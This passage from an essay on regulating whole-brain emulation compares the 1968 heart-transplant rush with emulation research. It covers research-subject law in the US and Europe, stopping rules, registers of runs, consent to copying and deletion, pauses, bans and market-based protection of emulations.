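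Bradley and Saad take deletion more seriously in their preprint. If each version of Emma is a distinct person, deleting one without leaving any trace is a serious wrong. Backups would not solve the problem, because the company would need some way to ensure that nobody eventually destroyed them too.

An operator could also choose which runs to report. Suppose a faulty version has a 5% chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If a team tried 20 such versions, with independent results, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass, and the team could publish that one and delete the rest. Linssen and Koene suggest that an operator could be liable for defects in an emulation or for damage from running it too crudely. That liability would give a dishonest operator another reason to hide failures.

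Even an honest operator would have trouble deciding what to count as a measure of suffering, a difficulty Metzinger calls the metric problem. He proposes that the smallest unit of suffering is a single moment in which a being experiences something bad as inescapably its own, and that researchers should begin by counting these moments. Nobody knows how to detect one in a machine. An operator could count runs, hours and deletions, but these might not show how much suffering occurred, since one long run might contain a great deal of it even if a thousand short runs contained none.

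## Who could stop the attempts, and what could be agreed beforehand?

In 1968 nobody could make heart surgeons follow the Board on Medicine's guidelines, and Barnard could refuse to pause. The rules for medical research are much stricter today. They would protect a source person who took part in experiments while alive, but most would stop applying at death, before the emulation first ran.

### Who counts as a research subject?

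The main American rules for research on people, usually called the Common Rule, are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects*. They apply to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and define a human subject as "a living individual". Another part of the Code, *Investigational Device Exemptions*, covers trials of medical devices, whoever pays for them.

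The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) governs trials of medicines and does not cover software. Its *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), on medical devices, covers software if the maker intends it for a medical purpose. The Council of Europe, a separate body, has a broader treaty. In the countries that have joined it, the *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (2005) applies to all health research involving interventions on people.

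This table shows whom each set of rules would protect as a research subject:

| Rules | Living source person | Dead source person | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule (US) | Yes, if a federal agency funds or regulates the work | No | Almost certainly not |
| Device trials (US) | Yes, if the team tests a medical device on the person | Unclear | Probably not |
| Device regulation (EU) | Yes, if the team tests a medical device on the person | Probably not | Probably not |
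| Research protocol (Council of Europe) | Yes, in countries that have joined | No | Depends on national law |

The American device rules leave it unclear whether a dead person can be a research subject. A subject can be a human "on whose specimen" a team uses an experimental device, and a preserved brain might count as a specimen. But the definition also requires the human to participate in the trial, and a dead person probably can't.

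The Council of Europe left each country to decide who counts as a person. Its *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (2005) excludes research on dead bodies and lists computer modelling among the alternatives researchers should use instead of experimenting on people. If an ethics committee did not consider an emulation a human subject, it might therefore welcome one as a way to spare people from experiments.

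If the research were federally funded, the Common Rule might require a review to protect the emulation's living relatives but not the emulation itself. The emulation would remember private things about its relatives, and a researcher who asked about these would be collecting identifiable information about living people.

Privacy law has a similar gap. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *Does the GDPR apply to deceased persons?*, confirms that the European Union's main privacy law does not cover dead people's data, which would presumably include a scan of a dead person's brain. But *Dead Ringers?*, a study of European data protection, finds that jurisdictions with almost half the population of the European Economic Area give the data of the dead some direct protection.

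### A privately funded attempt

Suppose an American company wanted to emulate a dying volunteer with its own money. If it first implanted experimental electrodes to record the volunteer's neurons, it would ordinarily need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people. It would then have to wait for a doctor to declare the volunteer dead, because removing the brain earlier would be killing. After that, the company could probably scan the brain and start the emulation without permission from any research regulator.

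The company's advertising could change this. The Code of Federal Regulations requires approval for trials of a risky device that its makers represent as supporting or sustaining human life. In the European Union, a device's intended purpose depends partly on the maker's promotional material. Selling emulation as a way to survive death would therefore give regulators a reason to step in. If the FDA treated the emulation as an experimental device, the company could charge American customers no more than its costs until the agency approved the device. The company might avoid these rules by describing the same program as a model of a brain.

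A company could also deny that it was doing research. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026), a paper on AI systems that model individual minds, warns that the ethics of human research does not clearly cover simulations that a clinic or an employer runs as ordinary business. The Common Rule covers only systematic work meant to produce general knowledge, and it excludes authorised defence and intelligence operations. It might therefore not apply to an army, or to a company that revived a paying customer.

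American officials could close part of the gap without new legislation, because the head of a federal department can extend the Common Rule to other research that the department funds or regulates. Extending it to a company that uses only its own money would probably require new legislation.

### Experience and evidence from animals

A rule requiring experience would have kept many surgeons out of the rush. Barring all but the five busiest teams would have prevented a little over half of the first 134 transplants, but it would not have stopped Cooley, who did the most transplants.

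Nobody has experience of running a human emulation, so a regulator would have to accept something else in its place, such as a validated emulation of a mouse. The Council of Europe requires a qualified and experienced clinician to supervise research on people. Applying that rule to emulation would at least involve someone used to looking for signs of distress.

A licensing authority could enforce such a rule, but a team might satisfy it by hiring one well-known expert. A group with a stolen emulation could run it without knowing how to scan a brain. Established teams could also abuse the system. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) warns that if emulations brought money or prestige, people would try to capture the licensing authority for their own ends.

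Heart surgeons had evidence from animals, but nobody had decided how good the results must be before surgeons operated on patients. The rush went ahead even though most of the animals had died within three months. A rule for human emulation would need to set that standard in advance. For example, it might require an emulated mouse to predict brain recordings that its makers had not used to build it, and to remember what the original mouse had learned.

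Governments and foundations could enforce this by refusing to pay for a human scan until a team had met the standard. That threat is powerful while a scan costs billions, but a rich backer could ignore it. A team could also ignore it by training a cheap imitation on recordings of someone's life and calling it an emulation.

The rule would also shift some of the risk to animals. Sandberg wants researchers to judge the treatment of an emulated animal by comparison with a real one. But Chomanski points out that the US Animal Welfare Act leaves out rats and mice. If the Act were extended to software with that exclusion in place, it would protect an emulated dog but not an emulated mouse, which researchers are much more likely to make.

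### Stopping rules and a register of runs

A stopping rule fixed in advance could have prevented most of the rush. Suppose some authority had ordered a halt once six of the first ten heart recipients worldwide had died within three months. According to later registry data, 69% of recipients died that soon. At that rate, the rule would have had an 83% chance of triggering a halt, compared with 5% if the treatment had killed 30% of patients in that time.

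Five of the first six recipients were dead by the end of February 1968. Cabrol's patient in Paris was the sixth to die, around the end of April, when surgeons had done only eight transplants. That death would have triggered the halt just before 3 May, when the pace picked up. A good threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and Blaiberg's recovery would have tempted many surgeons to ignore the rule. The rule would also have needed an authority that could count deaths in every country, and none existed.

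An emulation team would have to count something other than deaths, such as hours of incoherent activity or patterns of activity that accompany pain in people. Existing law offers a starting point. The American device rules require a written protocol and a risk analysis, and the Council of Europe requires countries to have a project re-examined if events during the research justify it. An outside monitor with the power to pause the program could enforce the limit. A team might try to escape the limit by calling each modified version a new emulation and restarting the count, so it would have to cover every version made from the same scan.

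The transplant registry began work after the rush had peaked. The Council of Europe's protocol requires researchers to report their results, but only after the research is finished. A compulsory register of emulations would need to open before the first run, and teams would have to enter each run before starting it. Otherwise, a team could report only the versions that did well. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the program file, so that an inspector could check which version had run.

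Data centres could refuse to host unregistered emulations, and journals could refuse to publish work on them. Neither would stop a company that owned its computers and did not want to publish. Chomanski suggests that outsiders might discover secret laboratories by monitoring energy use. If each of the 20,000 processors in Schons's estimate used about a kilowatt, a human emulation would draw some 20 megawatts. Outsiders could notice that, but ordinary AI work can use as much, so they could not tell from energy use alone what the computers were doing. Leaks seem more likely to expose a secret project because, as Chomanski also notes, a large project would need many staff, which makes secrets hard to keep.

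### Consent to copying and deletion

A source person would have to decide how many copies may run at once, whether they may work for money, who pays to look after a damaged one, and who may delete it. No heart donor's family faced these decisions. The Council of Europe's protocol requires researchers to tell participants about any further uses they foresee, including commercial ones.

Some people whose brains are scanned may have consented long before anyone could answer these questions. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* describes a proposal by Kenneth Hayworth to slice, scan and emulate a previously preserved brain. If the scan came fifty years after death, the consent would be at least fifty years old. And if a team combined data from many people, as Schons expects, each person could agree to share their own scan but could not consent on behalf of the resulting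 mind.

Even a well-informed source person probably could not consent on an emulation's behalf. If the emulation is the same person, they may withdraw consent, as any research participant may. If it is someone else, the source person had no right to volunteer them. Either way, the team should ask the emulation whether it consents as soon as it can answer.

Emergency medicine offers a model for research on people who cannot consent. Under the Council of Europe's protocol, a country may let doctors enrol such a patient when there is no time to ask a representative. The doctors must respect any objection they know the patient has made, and as soon as they reasonably can, they must ask for consent to continue. But if the research cannot directly benefit the patient's health, it may involve only minimal risk, which means at most a very slight and temporary harm. A first emulation could not meet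 that limit on risk. Its makers might argue that it benefits from existing at all, but that is far from the usual meaning of a health benefit.

The consent terms should also let an emulation refuse experiments without being paused or deleted. *Distributed Human Identity* (2026) proposes a system that makes AI copies of people from traces of their behaviour and, if a participant withdraws, immediately deletes everything linked to them. Under that rule, an emulation could refuse another test only by being deleted. If there are several copies, one copy's decision should not bind the others.

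An executor could ask a court to enforce these terms against the company that signed them, but the terms would be little use against a thief who never agreed to them. A company could also look for a source person willing to sign anything. DeBakey had a similar worry in 1968, when he warned surgeons not to exploit desperate patients.

### A pause after the first result

The cardiologists who asked for a three-month pause in 1968 did not tie it to any finding. A pause after the first emulation could last until independent researchers had examined the logs, repeated the tests and published an account of every run. It should stop new copies and rival attempts, but it need not freeze the first emulation, which might want to go on living and need care.

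Under the European Union's regulation on trials of medicines, the organisation running a trial can choose to halt it temporarily, but a member state can also impose a suspension. The heart surgeons' moratorium was mostly voluntary. A government would need a new law before it could suspend an attempt at emulation.

If only one group had a scan, inspectors could concentrate on it. A rival with its own scan would be harder to restrain, especially if scientists disputed whether the first emulation was genuine. The rival could then argue that there had been no first result, so the pause had not begun.

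### A ban, a voluntary code or competition

Metzinger's proposed ban would apply much earlier than any of these rules. It covers research that knowingly risks creating artificial consciousness, so it would forbid a human emulation however careful the protocol. But a team could defend itself by claiming to believe that software feels nothing. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), a policy paper, lists other unsettled details, including when the ban should start, what it should cover and which discoveries would justify ending it early. A ban that covered emulated flies would stop the animal work that Zanichelli and colleagues want completed before anyone attempts a mammal.

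Metzinger also wants society to fund research into artificial suffering while the ban lasts. He acknowledges that the findings could help malicious people create suffering more effectively.

The Carboncopies Foundation is trying to persuade researchers to adopt principles voluntarily. Its *Ethics Framework* has four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation began the work partly because it had seen people address the ethics of AI only after the technology was in use. It wants oversight in place before anyone needs it, and it invites the public to comment on the framework as it develops.

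A nonprofit cannot forbid anyone from running an emulation, so its framework has no more legal force than the 1968 guidelines. It might still have more influence, because the field is so small that a team that ignored a widely accepted code could have trouble hiring the experts it needed.

Scientists who grow brain organoids are already trying to agree on rules. In November 2025, dozens of scientists, ethicists and others met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. Their report, Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), discusses why existing oversight falls short and what cell donors should know. According to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research*, the report also recommends a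 worldwide system of ethical guidance. *Neural organoids* (2026), from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, made its own recommendations that May. None of this is binding yet, but it shows that a field can start discussing rules before a scandal.

Chomanski, a philosopher, distrusts both outright bans and central regulators. He argues that emulations would be extremely vulnerable because their creators could change or delete them at will. This matters because people do not always act justly. He concludes that someone must watch the creators, but regulators are imperfect people too. He cites studies that found that investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and adds that researchers lack good ways to measure whether review boards protect anyone.

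Chomanski would rather let emulations choose their protectors. An emulation that earned money could pay a security company and switch to another if the service was poor. Companies would look for mistreated emulations because each one would be a possible customer. Countries could also compete for emulations by offering them citizenship in return for taxes. Emulated animals could not sign contracts, so he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

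This might work for healthy emulations that were cheap to run. But the first ones would probably cost far more to run than they could earn, so they would have no money for protection. Damaged early emulations would need protection most, but one that was confused or could not speak would be no more able than an emulated mouse to hire help.

Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves a person's identity, the source person could hire a protection company before the procedure. A wealthy source person could leave money for inspections and legal fees. But some central authority would first have to change the law so that a court would accept that the company could act for the emulation.

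The heart transplants are also evidence against relying on scattered institutions, since no hospital's committee was responsible for counting deaths at other hospitals. Still, Chomanski is right that a central authority can be captured or ignorant, and his scheme would give someone outside the operator's control a reason to look for abuse.

### Would limits hand the lead to someone else?

Barnard raised this objection to the proposed federal commission in 1968. If a country restricted emulation today, the work might move to a less careful one. Chomanski worries that a ban would encourage black markets run by unscrupulous people. He also admits that his own plan could start a race to the bottom, in which countries attract emulation research by narrowing their definition of abuse. He does not know how to prevent this.

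Shumway's cautious programme at Stanford came to lead the field of heart transplantation, so the Americans did not lose their lead by being careful. Most of the teams that had hurried to operate gained little from starting early and gave up. Likewise, a team that rushed out a flawed emulation could become famous without being any closer to a good one.

Rules can also apply to research done abroad. Under the Council of Europe's protocol, anyone in a member country who directs research elsewhere must make sure that it follows the same principles. A similar rule for emulation would make it harder for a company based in a member country to avoid the rules by running its experiments in another country. It would not apply to a company based entirely outside the agreement. If scans became cheap or a finished emulation leaked, there could be many such groups, and the objection would be much stronger.

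A country could, on its own, require teams to register each run and agree on terms with the source person without giving rivals much advantage. Registering might take a few minutes, and agreeing on terms a few weeks. A rule that teams wait for a successful mouse emulation could delay them by years, so countries would probably need to adopt it together.
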